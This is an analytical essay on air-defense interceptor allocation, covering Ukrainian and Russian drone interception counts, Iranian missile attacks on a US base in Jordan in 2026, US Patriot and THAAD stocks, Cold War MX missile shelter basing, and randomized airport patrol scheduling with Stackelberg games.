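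Including decoys in the interception rate can make the defense look better than it is. If Russia launches 60 Shaheds and 40 decoys, and Ukraine stops 45 of the Shaheds while every decoy crashes or gets shot down, the interception rate is 85%, even though a quarter of the Shaheds got through. In Anokhin's figures for December 2025, hits came to 17% of all launches but 29% of the attack drones.

Those hit rates also don't account for the many drones that get past the defenses and hit nothing. In every month of 2025, Anokhin's hits and interceptions add up exactly to the number of launches. In May 2026, 634 drones got past the defenses, but Welsch counted only 458 locations hit. He concludes that Russian drones had become less accurate, though some of the other 176 could have been decoys, and several drones may have hit the same place.

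Monthly interception totals can change because officials change what they count. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) lists 4,657 propeller and jet Shaheds and has no entry for decoys. The ministry's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) counts 7,143 drones, including Gerberas and Parodiyas. It calls the Gerbera an attack drone and only the Parodiya a decoy.

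The General Staff's October figure, which covers only Shaheds, was 4,859. If the two bodies otherwise counted the same way, the difference of about 2,300 consists of Gerberas and Parodiyas. In that case, Ukraine stopped only slightly more Shaheds in October than in September, and Russia was sending at least as many Gerberas and Parodiyas as a year earlier. Owl Insight thinks few of the drones are now Parodiyas, so most of the 2,300 would be Gerberas. Including the 2,300 would raise October's interception rate from 75% to at most 82%, still well below May's.

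None of these counts shows how many interceptors Ukraine used on decoys, which is the best measure of whether the decoys worked. Ukraine has good reason to keep that number secret.

### Ukrainian drones and Russian interceptors

Russia faces the same problem at home. Ukraine sends large numbers of drones against refineries, factories and military sites, and Russia has to protect a much larger territory than Ukraine does. By January 2026, the attacks were presumably forcing Russia to ration its air defense ammunition, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's monitor. In June, Ukrainian intelligence indicated that Russia might be using interceptor missiles faster than it could build them, according to CBS News' *Ukraine's deep strikes leaving Russia short on air defense missiles* (2026).

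Russia's Defense Ministry claims to have shot down 19,105 Ukrainian drones in October 2026 and 15,848 in November. Owl Insight considers these figures heavily manipulated, and they don't include the drones that got through. But if they are roughly right and Russia used a missile on only one drone in ten, it fired nearly 1,600 missiles in November.

The evidence that Russia is short of interceptors is weaker than the evidence that it uses many of them. Reports of a shortage come mainly from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in showing that the campaign works, and Russia does not publish its interceptor stocks. Russia could still run short even if every launch looked justified, because a refinery is worth far more than the missile fired at a drone heading for it. But a missile is worth more than its price if Russia can't replace it before the next raid.

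## Repeated Iranian attacks on US bases in Jordan, July 2026

The United States has also been using interceptors faster than it can replace them. It fired many of its best ones at Iranian missiles between February and April 2026, some to defend Israel. After a ceasefire in April and an interim deal in June, fighting resumed in July over control of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. US aircraft bombed Iran for 13 nights in a row, and Iran fired missiles and drones at US bases in several neighboring countries.

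The deadliest of these attacks killed three US soldiers on July 17 at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base, near Azraq. The base had become a hub for US aircraft flying missions over Iran.

### Five days of attacks

Iran had fired at the base before. On June 11, Jordan's military said it had shot down 20 missiles heading for the Azraq area, according to Shafaq News' *Jordan intercepts 20 Iranian missiles targeting Al-Azraq Base* (2026).

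Iran sent waves of drones and ballistic missiles at the base on five consecutive days in July, according to the New York Times report *How Iran Adapted Its Attacks as U.S. War Munitions Dwindled* (Schmitt and Cooper, 2026). The public record of those days is incomplete. Jordan reportedly shot down three ballistic missiles early on July 15 (Iran International, *Jordan intercepts three ballistic missiles from Iran*, 2026) and eight missiles the next morning (Aletihad, *Jordan intercepts eight Iranian missiles*, 2026). Iran also fired at bases in Kuwait and Bahrain on those two days, and all three countries seemed to have stopped the attacks, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 16, 2026*.

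Iran fired at least three ballistic missiles at the base within 24 hours on July 17. Al-Monitor's *US launches fresh strikes on Iran, reinforces air assets in region* (2026) calls this the first time in the war that Iran is known to have hit the base with ballistic missiles. But two US officials said an attack earlier that week had caused minor injuries there, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026*. Both accounts could be right if a drone caused the earlier injuries.

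Early reports, including D'Urso (2026), *Two U.S. Service Members Killed, One Missing in Iranian Attack*, listed two soldiers dead and one missing. The death toll later rose to three. All three served in air defense units, although an official said they were not operating the defenses at the time, according to The Intercept's *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*. According to Schmitt and Cooper, the week's attacks in Jordan also wounded more than 100 other troops and damaged several aircraft. On July 18, Jordan reported shooting down another ten missiles and four drones.

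Nobody has published how many interceptors the defenders fired that week. Jordan's counts for July 15, 16 and 18 add up to 21 missiles. If the defenders fired two interceptors at each, they used 42, some of which may have been Jordan's own. That is a small part of the US stock, but so is the number held at any single base. Sending more interceptors to Jordan could have meant taking them from another base under attack. From July 17 to 20, Iran carried out at least 31 missile and drone attacks on Bahrain, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait and commercial ships, according to JINSA's *Iran War Update 7.20.26* (2026).

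### What the United States had left

The US military defends against ballistic missiles mainly with Patriot and THAAD, which intercepts missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot. *Renewed Iran war raises US missile supply concerns* (Dunlop, 2026) reports that the military had more than 2,300 Patriot interceptors and more than 450 THAAD interceptors before the war. The exact figures are secret, and public estimates of how many remain differ. Fox News reported the first estimate in the table below, and Svan (2026) reported the other two in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes.

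| Estimate | Basis | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, for the fighting up to April | Budget documents, past purchases and reported use | 1,060–1,430 used | – |
| CSIS, July 27 | Public information on use, production and stocks | 759–827 left, about a third of the prewar stock | 234–278 left, of 452 |
| CNN, early August | Unnamed sources familiar with a recent inventory assessment | About half used | Nearly 80% used |

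If the prewar totals are right, CNN's percentages imply that about 1,150 Patriots and 90 THAADs remain. That is more Patriots than CSIS estimates, but far fewer THAADs. CNN's sources may have seen real inventory figures, but readers can't check what they counted. CSIS explains its method, but has to estimate how many interceptors the military fired. CSIS's figures also vary. Army Times (2026), citing the July analysis, reported that 65% of the Patriots were gone, while CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* puts the share at about half.

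The difference between the two CSIS estimates in the table suggests that the military fired roughly 40 to 480 Patriots after the April ceasefire, if new deliveries are left out.

The Pentagon denies a shortage. On August 4, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called CNN's report "NOT TRUE". A week earlier, a spokesman had said that the military "has everything it needs" (Finley, 2026, *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack*). President Trump told reporters that stocks were sufficient but that he would like more of the sophisticated weapons.

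CSIS partly agrees with the Pentagon. It thinks the United States has enough interceptors for any plausible course of the war with Iran, but worries more about a future war with China. The military received 172 Patriots in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). At that rate, replacing the roughly 1,500 that CSIS thinks are gone would take almost nine years. The Pentagon has since signed agreements meant to triple Patriot production, but a new missile takes about two years from contract to delivery.

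US commanders probably still had interceptors to fire in July, but they had more reason to save each one than they had in February.

### Why a second wave is hard to plan for

Suppose a battery has ten interceptors, each with a 70% chance of destroying its target. Five missiles arrive tonight, and five more may arrive tomorrow, before any resupply. The missiles come in too fast for the crew to see whether one shot has hit before firing another. The table shows how many missiles get through on average.

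| Rule | If only tonight's wave comes | If both waves come |
|---|---|---|
| Two interceptors per missile | 0.45 | 5.45 |
| One interceptor per missile | 1.5 | 3 |

Suppose a battery has ten interceptors, each of which misses 30% of the time, and faces five missiles on each of two nights. If it fires two interceptors at each missile, both miss 9% of the time, so on average 0.45 missiles get through on the first night. The battery is then empty, and all five missiles get through on the second night. If it fires one interceptor at each missile, an average of 1.5 get through each night.

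Which rule is better depends on how likely a second wave is. Firing a second interceptor at a missile tonight stops an extra 0.21 missiles on average, because it helps only if the first one misses. Saving it for tomorrow stops an average of 0.7 missiles if there is a second wave and none if there isn't. The battery should save it if the chance of a second wave is more than 0.21/0.7, or 30%.

The defender has to guess the chance of another wave, but the attacker knows whether one is coming. An attacker who also knows that the battery always fires two interceptors per missile can be sure that the second wave will face none. Ten interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success, destroy at most seven missiles on average, so at least three of ten missiles get through under any policy. The overload is therefore 3, and the two-shot rule has an exploitability of 2.45.

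This attacker cannot exploit the one-shot rule, but the rule is harder to defend politically. If the second wave never comes, the commander will have let through an extra missile on average while five interceptors went unused, and will have to explain that to the families of anyone the missile killed.

The commander faces this decision repeatedly over five days. If he or she treats each attack as the last, the battery would run out of interceptors early, but saving them for a long campaign lets more missiles through on the first night.

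### A model of defense against a sequence of missiles

The battery can avoid much of this dilemma if it has time to see whether its first shots hit. It can fire one interceptor at each of tonight's five missiles, then one more at each missile that survives. On average this takes 6.5 interceptors and lets 0.45 missiles through, as few as if it had fired all ten at once. The remaining 3.5 interceptors stop about half of tomorrow's wave, so 3 missiles get through over the two nights. The battery does as well as the better rule whether or not tomorrow's wave comes, so it doesn't have to guess.

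Atkinson and Kress, of the Naval Postgraduate School, proved a more general version of this result in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* (2025). They model a defender with a fixed stock of interceptors who faces identical missiles arriving one at a time. The defender knows the probability of each possible number of missiles, but not how many will come. Each interceptor has the same chance of destroying its target, independent of the others. The defender has a few opportunities to fire at each missile, and after each opportunity sees without error whether the missile is still flying. The full model adds jamming and lasers, which never run out.

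If an attack is certain to continue after the defender runs out of interceptors, the defender destroys the most missiles by firing only one interceptor at a time at each missile. Firing two together risks wasting one, because both may hit. With single shots, every hit destroys a different missile, so the average number destroyed is the number of interceptors multiplied by the chance of a kill. Ten interceptors, each with a 70% chance of a kill, would destroy seven missiles on average.

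If interceptors are plentiful, no single rule is best, because firing more at each missile lets fewer missiles through but uses more interceptors. Atkinson and Kress show that the defender should still spread the shots over as many separate opportunities as possible, and save any larger salvo for the last one. Most of the benefit comes from the first look, and further looks add much less, especially when the interceptors are accurate.

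The July attacks fit the model's assumptions only loosely. Iran mixed drones with missiles, and very fast missiles, or several arriving together, leave defenders less time to check whether one interceptor has hit before firing another. Atkinson and Kress also focus on cases where interceptors are plentiful, because attackers often fire fewer than ten missiles at a time. Jordan's counts of three and eight are consistent with that, but a base with plenty of interceptors for any one night can still run short over five nights.

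### What US forces let through

Commanders can also save interceptors by not firing at some missiles. According to The Yeshiva World's *MUNITIONS RUNNING LOW*, NBC News reported on July 24 that US commanders were deliberately not intercepting some Iranian missiles and drones that were off course or not expected to hit US forces. A US official also told The Intercept that forces let some missiles through, but only when they judged that the missiles would not endanger American lives.

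This resembles Iron Dome's impact-point filter combined with preferential defense. Commanders had even let Iran hit US bases with no personnel, according to *NBC News*, a summary of the same report by the Russian radio station Говорит Москва. Another Russian summary, *NBC выяснил, как США в конфликте с Ираном экономят дорогостоящие перехватчики* (Петров, 2026), reports that officials knew of no deaths or injuries from the practice but admitted that it carried risks.

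It is unclear how much the shortage contributed to this practice. The official who spoke to The Intercept blamed depleted stocks, but both Russian summaries date the practice to the first days of the war, when the United States still had most of its interceptors. Commanders probably never wanted to waste a Patriot on a missile bound for empty desert, and they probably became more willing to accept damage as stocks fell.

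The accounts also differ on what the rule protects. The official mentioned only American lives, whereas in the Russian summaries the rule also covers important sites in the region. If US forces defended only Americans, Iran could hit power stations in Jordan and Kuwait without facing Patriot missiles, unless those countries fired their own.

### Whether Iran exploited the rule

Iran had little to gain from the rule at Muwaffaq Salti. An attacker exploiting it would aim at empty bases, which would be easy to hit. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 24, 2026* says Iran instead aimed at sleeping quarters and recreation facilities to cause a steady flow of US casualties and build pressure on Washington to stop the bombing. Under the rule as officials described it, US forces would try to stop those missiles. NBC's report came out a week after the three soldiers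 died, so Iran can't have learned of the rule from it before that attack.

A missile that can steer late in its flight could exploit the rule differently, by seeming to head for open ground and then turning toward a barracks. US officials said Iran was using very fast missiles that maneuver on the way down, but analysts at the Institute for the Study of War did not know which missiles hit the base. Maneuvering also makes a missile harder to hit when defenders do fire. There is no public evidence that US forces misjudged where the missile was heading.

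The strongest case that Iran exploited the predictable engagement rules of air defenses is in Kuwait, where it hit power and desalination plants on July 17 and 18. The Institute for the Study of War gives a simpler explanation for the first attack in its *Iran Update Special Report, July 17, 2026*. It thinks Iran was possibly retaliating for US strikes on its bridges and trying to deter strikes on its own power plants.

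Schmitt and Cooper instead describe attrition, in which repeated attacks made US forces use up Patriot interceptors until a missile got through on the fifth day. The order of events and the shortage both support this. But the defenders had not run out of interceptors everywhere, because Jordan reported shooting down ten missiles the day after the deaths, and the US military said it had intercepted every missile in another Iranian attack on July 28. If attrition was the cause, the shortage was probably local and brief, or crews were already firing fewer interceptors at each missile.

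An Iranian spokesman claimed that Iran had also hit six Patriot radars between July 8 and 22. The US military did not respond to The Intercept's questions about the claim. If it is true, some batteries may have been unable to fire, no matter how many interceptors they had.

Luck is also a serious possibility. If each of 20 missiles has a 5% chance of getting through, there is a 64% chance that at least one does, even if the defenders have a full stock of interceptors and the attacker doesn't know which missiles they ignore. CBS News' *Iran is evading U.S. defenses to kill and wound American soldiers* rejects the idea that a single missile "leaked through", and quotes a retired Jordanian general who says Iran is developing new techniques. The number of wounded and the damage at other bases make luck alone less convincing. Attrition, better missiles and luck could all have contributed, and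 each fits the evidence better than exploitation of the rule about which missiles to ignore.

Iran could still have exploited a different rule, the number of interceptors fired at each missile, by depleting the defenders' supply. If crews fired freely on the first four days and had too few interceptors left on the fifth, a more sparing rule might have saved lives. If they were already firing sparingly, the deaths came from overload. Only the US military has the logs needed to determine which happened.

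### How a shortage reveals the rule

On July 27, Park warned in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, a CSIS analysis, that low stocks might force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions. US forces might, for example, fire fewer interceptors at each incoming missile. Park predicted this without leaked orders, and Iran could have done the same.

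A defender with plenty of interceptors can fire one, two or three at each missile and change the number from night to night, so an enemy has to watch closely to learn the rule. But a battery with only as many interceptors as there are incoming missiles should fire one at each. If it has fewer, it can't fire at every missile, and will presumably ignore those likely to do the least harm. An enemy who knows how many interceptors are left and assumes the defender is competent can work out most of the rule.

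Iran knew how much it had fired, so it could be sure that US forces were not using Patriots on everything. By late July it had launched between 8,000 and 9,000 missiles and drones across the region, according to the official who spoke to The Intercept. Firing one Patriot at each would have taken more than three times the prewar US stock. Other weapons and other countries dealt with many of them.

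Cheap interceptors like Ukraine's would free Patriots from drone defense, making the engagement rule harder for attackers to guess. They would not help against ballistic missiles, for which Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD. Navy ships carry interceptors that could stop ballistic missiles, but the ships are generally too far away.

The Pentagon therefore has reason to hide the size of the stock, and a denial like Hegseth's doesn't reveal much, since the Pentagon would deny a shortage whether or not it had one. Iran also can't infer from national totals how many interceptors a particular base has at a given moment, which is what determines the crew's choices. But the Pentagon can't keep the general shortage secret while asking Congress to pay for replacements. It has requested $95 billion for munitions in the 2027 budget and another $21 billion in a supplement for the war.

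## Silo defenses with public rules and secret assignments

Cold War planners in the United States had to assume that the Soviet Union would know how many interceptors they had and the rule for using them. Some proposed defending only part of the US nuclear missile force and keeping secret which part, so that the defense could work despite that knowledge.

The missiles were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos at known positions. By 1981, many Americans believed that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy perhaps 90% of them in a surprise attack, according to *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981), a report for Congress. Aiming one warhead at each of the 1,052 silos would have used only about a quarter of the Soviet warheads suited to attacking silos. Skeptics answered that nobody could rehearse such an attack and that the first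 explosions might disable the warheads arriving after them.

### One hundred silos and twenty interceptors

Suppose a country has 100 identical silos and 20 interceptors that never miss. It assigns each interceptor in advance to a different silo, and the interceptor can protect only that silo. Any warhead that gets through destroys its target.

An attacker who knows which silos are defended can destroy all 100 with 120 warheads, by sending one to each of the 80 undefended silos and two to each of the 20 defended ones. If the attacker knows only the rule, it has to send two to every silo to be certain of destroying them all, which takes 200.

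Secrecy also helps against an attacker with fewer than 200 warheads. With 120 warheads and no knowledge of the assignment, the best attack sends one to every silo and a second to 20 random silos. On average, four of those 20 are defended, so 16 silos survive. No other way of assigning the interceptors in advance can guarantee more. The overload is therefore 84 silos, and a known assignment has an exploitability of 16.

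This is a randomized policy, so the defender has to choose the protected silos by lot or by another method the attacker can't guess. If the defender expects a very large attack, it should put two interceptors at some silos, as in the last column of the table. In both cases with secret assignments, the attacker knows how many silos have one or two interceptors but not which ones.

| Warheads | Survivors if the assignment is known | Survivors if 20 secret silos have one interceptor each | Survivors if 8 secret silos have one and 6 have two |
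|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| 120 | 0 | 16 | 12.4 |
| 150 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Spreading the interceptors out is better below 150 warheads and doubling up is better above that, but the attacker chooses how many warheads to send. *Robust preallocated preferential defense* (Bracken, Brooks and Falk, 1987) addresses this problem for identical targets. The attacker knows how many interceptors there are but not which targets they are assigned to defend, and picks the size of the attack from a given range. The defender chooses a strategy that does well across the range, even if it isn't the best for any particular size. A computer model, the *Robust Preallocated Preferential Defense Model*, also handles targets that differ.

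The mathematics was already well developed by then. *Preferential Strategies* works out the best attacks and defenses for any whole number of targets and weapons, given what each side knows. Matheson solved the game for perfect weapons and later for interceptors that sometimes miss. In 1972, Eckler and Burr published a book-length survey of such models.

Another approach, named after Prim and Read of Bell Laboratories, doesn't need secrecy. The defender places interceptors so that the attacker gains no more per warhead at one target than at another. If a target worth 3 has two perfect interceptors and a target worth 1 has none, the first takes three warheads to destroy and the second takes one. Either way the attacker gains 1 per warhead, even with full knowledge of the defense. If the interceptors sometimes miss, the defender fires more of them at the first warheads to arrive than at later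 ones. The approach works well when targets differ in value, but does little for 100 equal silos with only 20 interceptors.

### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

In 1979 President Carter proposed to hide the missiles themselves. The United States was developing the MX, a large new ICBM that would carry ten warheads. The Air Force would build 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah and move 200 MX missiles among them, each within its own cluster of 23. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) explained to the public the reasons for the plan. The only thing the Soviet Union wasn't supposed to know was which shelters were occupied.

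To keep the missile's location secret, the plan was to put a dummy in every empty shelter. Each dummy would be a 500,000-pound arch of steel and concrete that imitated the missile's weight and other detectable features. Whenever the transporter stopped at one shelter in a cluster, it would stop at all 23 and appear to make the same exchange at each.

The plan also let the Soviet Union check the number of missiles, as arms control required. Crews could open ports in the shelters so that Soviet satellites could see that a cluster held no more than the one missile allowed. An earth mound that took at least a day to move would block the cluster's entrance, making it hard to slip in another. A check that exposed the missile would presumably require another shuffle.

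Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied the plan and its alternatives in *MX Missile Basing* (1981). It found five ways of basing the missile that looked feasible, but each had serious risks, high costs or other large drawbacks.

OTA assumed that a warhead aimed at a shelter had an 85% chance of destroying it. If the Soviet Union has no more warheads than there are shelters, and aims at most one at each, then on average

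**surviving missiles = missiles × (1 − 0.85 × warheads ÷ shelters)**

Air Force planners expected the Soviet Union to have about 2,700 accurate warheads available for such an attack if both countries kept to SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States had signed but not ratified. By this formula, about 100 of the 200 missiles would survive. If the Soviet Union knew where the missiles were, it could aim two warheads at each, 400 in all, and four or five missiles would survive.

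OTA estimated that without the treaty, the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads to use against the shelters by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. The second and third rows of the table show the OTA figures that Medalia cites for ensuring that 100 missiles survive, and the formula gives the same results.

| Soviet warheads | Missiles | Shelters | Surviving missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 200 | 4,600 | About 100 |
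| 7,000 | 360 | 8,250 | About 100 |
| 12,000 | 550 | 12,500 | About 100 |
| 2,700 | 100 | 1,000 | About 2 |

The last row shows a cheaper version that the Reagan administration considered in 1981. The Soviet Union could have aimed two warheads at every shelter, so the formula no longer applies, and the 900 empty shelters would have saved no missiles. A secret location helps only if the attacker has too few warheads to hit every possible location this hard.

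### Interceptors in the shell game

The Army's low-altitude defense, or LoAD, was meant to make an attacker use more warheads on each shelter. It was a mobile unit with a radar, a computer and reportedly three small nuclear-armed interceptors, and it would hide in a shelter near the missile it protected. When an attack came, explosive charges would open the shelter's roof, and the unit would have less than ten seconds to destroy a warhead after detecting it.

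Medalia gives an example with one interceptor per cluster of 23 shelters. The Soviet Union sends one warhead to each shelter, and the unit fires only at the warhead heading for the missile. Destroying the missile then takes another 23 warheads, for a total of 46. If the attacker knew the missile's location, the same interceptor would raise the number needed only from one to two. With secrecy, a single interceptor forces the attacker to use 23 times as many extra warheads, as long as it works and the unit survives long enough to fire it.

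GAO's *Potential of LoAD Ballistic Missile Defense System for Protecting the MX Missile* (1980) describes an Army demonstration program meant to allow LoAD to be deployed soon after the program ended. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought LoAD could force the Soviet Union to use two warheads per shelter. It thought forcing the use of several per shelter would be "exceedingly difficult", partly because the defense unit would have to keep working with nuclear explosions about a mile away.

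The defense could also give away the missile's location. A dummy only had to imitate a missile, but the LoAD unit had to look like both a missile and a dummy while still working as a weapon. Because its interceptors had a short range, a Soviet analyst who found the unit would know that the missile was close by. Suppose this narrowed the search to five shelters. Two warheads aimed at each would overcome a single interceptor, so ten warheads would destroy a missile that would have taken 23 with no defense at all.

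### Choosing after the attack has started

In the 100-silo example, the defender commits to an assignment first, and the attacker moves without seeing it. In a variation of this example, any of the 20 interceptors can reach any silo, and the defender can see where every warhead is heading before firing.

Against 120 warheads, a defender with 100 silos and 20 interceptors saves 20 silos by choosing ones that have only one warhead coming. Against 200 warheads, two per silo, it saves ten. To be sure of destroying every silo, the attacker must send 21 warheads to each, or 2,100 in all, because the defender could use all its interceptors to save any silo that faced 20 or fewer. Even if the attacker knows the rule perfectly, a spy can't find out in advance which silos will be defended, because the defender doesn't choose them until it sees where the warheads are going.

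Such a defense requires long-range interceptors and radars that can sort out a massive attack in time. Attack planners sometimes assumed they would face the strongest possible defense. *A Force Effectiveness Model with Area Defense of Targets*, for example, gives the defense maximum information and capability, then looks for the best attack against it.

Engineers hoped to get some of this flexibility from a layered defense of ordinary silos, which would first try to intercept warheads in space and then use LoAD or something similar against the rest. Medalia reports an OTA example with eight warheads aimed at one silo. If the upper layer stops each warhead 85% of the time, and the lower layer has a 70% chance against the first to arrive and 50% against the second, the silo has a 62% chance of surviving. If the upper layer's rate is 65%, the silo's chance falls to 22%. The upper layer was still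 an early experiment, and OTA considered relying on it risky.

The attacker can also regain the last move by attacking in waves. If it can see the result of each shot before firing the next, every warhead either destroys a silo or uses up an interceptor. In the example, 120 warheads are enough again, whether or not the defender chose the silos in advance. The OTA study's *Acronyms and Glossary* calls this tactic "shoot-look-shoot". LoAD's supporters thought it unrealistic because Soviet satellites and sensors might be jammed or destroyed, and the United States could launch its surviving missiles between waves.

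### Cities, leaks and more warheads

Preferential defense suits silos because the defender needs only some of them to survive. Twenty surviving missiles with ten warheads each could still do terrible damage to the attacker, and knowing this might deter the attack. But losing 80 cities out of 100 would be a catastrophe, and no government could easily tell its citizens that it would draw lots to decide which cities to defend. Israel apparently favored cities over air bases in 2024, but it was choosing between kinds of target, and it gave the cities as much protection as it could.

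People near the planned shelters had a similar objection, because the plan protected missiles by giving the Soviet Union thousands of extra targets, most of them empty. In May 1981 the Mormon Church, to which more than 70% of Utahns belonged, warned that an attack would nearly annihilate what its members had built. Supporters replied that the shelters would deter an attack, and that a Soviet first strike would hit so many other targets that the shelters would add relatively few deaths.

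The secret also had to last for decades. Guy Barasch of Los Alamos National Laboratory thought the Air Force could keep it through the 1980s but had "concerns about 20 or 25 years from now". U.S. officials might not have known if it had leaked. Supporters planned to have a team of experts constantly try to find the missiles, using better information than Soviet spies were likely to get. They also argued that Soviet leaders could never be sure enough of a leak to risk their country on it. That is a good argument about deterrence, but it would not protect the missiles if Soviet leaders attacked anyway and their information was right.

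The Soviet Union could overwhelm the shelters by building more warheads, even if the secret held. It could count the shelters from space, whereas the United States could only estimate the number of Soviet warheads and would have to decide years ahead how many shelters to build. Critics feared that the Soviet Union would fit 20 warheads instead of ten on its largest ICBM. Supporters pointed out that using 23 warheads to destroy ten was a poor trade, and hoped this would persuade Moscow to accept limits.

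### What became of the proposals

On October 2, 1981, within weeks of OTA's study, President Reagan abandoned the 4,600-shelter plan. His administration then proposed packing 100 silos so closely together that the first warheads to explode would disable those behind them, but Congress refused to pay for it. Starting in 1986, the Air Force put 50 MX missiles in old Minuteman silos in Wyoming. It retired the last of the missiles in 2005.

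The Army renamed LoAD "Sentry" but never deployed it. A full version would have violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which by then limited each side to one site with 100 interceptors and banned mobile launchers. The United States had used its one site to defend silos in North Dakota with an earlier system, Safeguard, which it shut down in 1976 after a few months of full operation. The MX missiles in Wyoming had no interceptors to defend them and stood in silos whose positions the Soviet Union had known for years.

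## Random police patrols at Los Angeles airport

The United States never built the MX shelters, so nobody found out whether a public rule with a secret assignment would have worked for decades. Police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) have tried the same idea on a much smaller scale. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to decide which roads into the airport would have checkpoints, and that November they also began using it to assign bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals.

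The police didn't have enough officers to watch every road and terminal. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), under their old schedule they staffed one checkpoint all day and moved it to a different road each day, in a fixed, repeating order. Anyone who wrote down one full cycle knew where the checkpoint would be on any later date. The order also wasn't based on which roads led to the most important targets.

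### How ARMOR made a schedule

*Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes ARMOR, the program they built for the airport police. Officers entered the number of checkpoints, the length of each time slot and the number of days to schedule. ARMOR combined these with traffic figures and payoffs, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be for the police and for the attacker. The payoffs depended on the road, because some roads lead to more valuable targets and heavy traffic makes it harder to catch anyone. They also depended on the attacker, since a well-financed terrorist can do more damage than an amateur. The police wanted the program to consider four types of attacker, each with its own probability.

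ARMOR treated the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. In this model, the police move first by choosing the odds of each possible combination of checkpoints. Each type of attacker sees those odds, then picks the road that best suits its purposes or stays away. The program searched for the odds that gave the police the best result after the attackers responded.

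With one type of attacker, the search is fairly easy. The program starts with the odds that would make road 1 the attacker's best choice, and picks the ones that are best for the police. It repeats this for every other road and keeps the best result. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm analyzed this method in 2006. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard when there are several types of attacker, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case.

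In the dog patrol problem, an attacker could target one of seven terminals or stay away. With these eight options each, four types of attacker could respond in 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, and the police had 784 options of their own. ARMOR's solver, DOBSS, avoids listing the combinations by handling each type's response separately within one optimization. It solved the four-type game within 80 seconds, while the older method could not finish a three-type game in 20 minutes.

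Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three roads, A, B and C, of which only A and B lead to valuable targets. The solver might assign a 70% chance to guarding A and B, 15% to guarding A and C, and 15% to guarding B and C. A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C would have one 30% of the time.

ARMOR then made the draw and showed the officers a spreadsheet of the checkpoints for each time slot. They could force or forbid a checkpoint, for example after a tip about a particular road. Doing this often would make the checkpoints predictable again. If the officers in the example always forbade road C, the program would have to choose A and B every time. It therefore warned them when they forbade a likely combination or forced an unlikely one, but left the decision to them. By 2010, according to Taylor and colleagues, the police had in practice left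 the recommended schedules unchanged.

### Why the police could publish the odds

In the example, an attacker who learns the odds knows that road C is open 70% of the time and that A and B are each open 15% of the time, but still doesn't know whether road A will be open tomorrow. The solver calculates these odds on the assumption that the attacker will know them, and it leaves C open so often because an attack there would do little harm.

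In a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, the defender loses nothing by publishing the best odds. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The lowest average loss that the defender can guarantee when the attacker knows the odds equals the highest average loss that the attacker can guarantee without knowing them. In the earlier example with targets worth 3 and 1, an attacker who knows nothing about the odds can aim at the larger target one time in four and do 0.75 of damage on average, whatever the defender does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) note in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later used the idea of a player who commits first to explain such values. Secrecy can still help against a badly informed attacker, who might waste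 an attack on a target so minor that the best defense ignores it.

A fixed schedule is a special case of a random one. *Game Theory in defence applications* (Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a strategy that gives one action a probability of 1 and every other action 0. Publishing those probabilities reveals the action, so the theorem offers no protection unless the fixed schedule is the best schedule available.

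The airport game is not zero-sum, because even an attacker who gets caught may benefit from the publicity. In such games, announcing the odds can help the leader. Pita and colleagues show this with a small game. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower picks C | Follower picks D |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader picks A** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader picks B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

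If both choose at the same time, the leader picks A because it gives 1 more than B whatever the follower does. The follower therefore picks C, and the leader gets 2. But if the leader announces that a fair coin will decide between A and B, the follower does better with D, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. Picking A slightly less than two-thirds of the time raises this to almost 3.67.

The follower has to believe the announcement, though, because once the follower has settled on D, the leader would gain by dropping the coin toss and picking A. The leader also needs to know the follower's payoffs well enough to predict the response. Under these conditions, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011), a leader who announces the best odds does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both sides move at once.

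The police may not know whether an attacker has been watching, and the best patrol odds against an informed attacker are not always the best against an uninformed one. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the police can safely use the odds for an informed attacker in both cases if the attacker hits only one target and any unit that can guard a group of targets can also guard just some of them. LAX meets the second condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place. Air marshals don't meet it because they have to fly complete round trips. However, the odds for an informed attacker failed to suit an uninformed one in less than 6% of simulated games with one attack and constraints like the marshals'.

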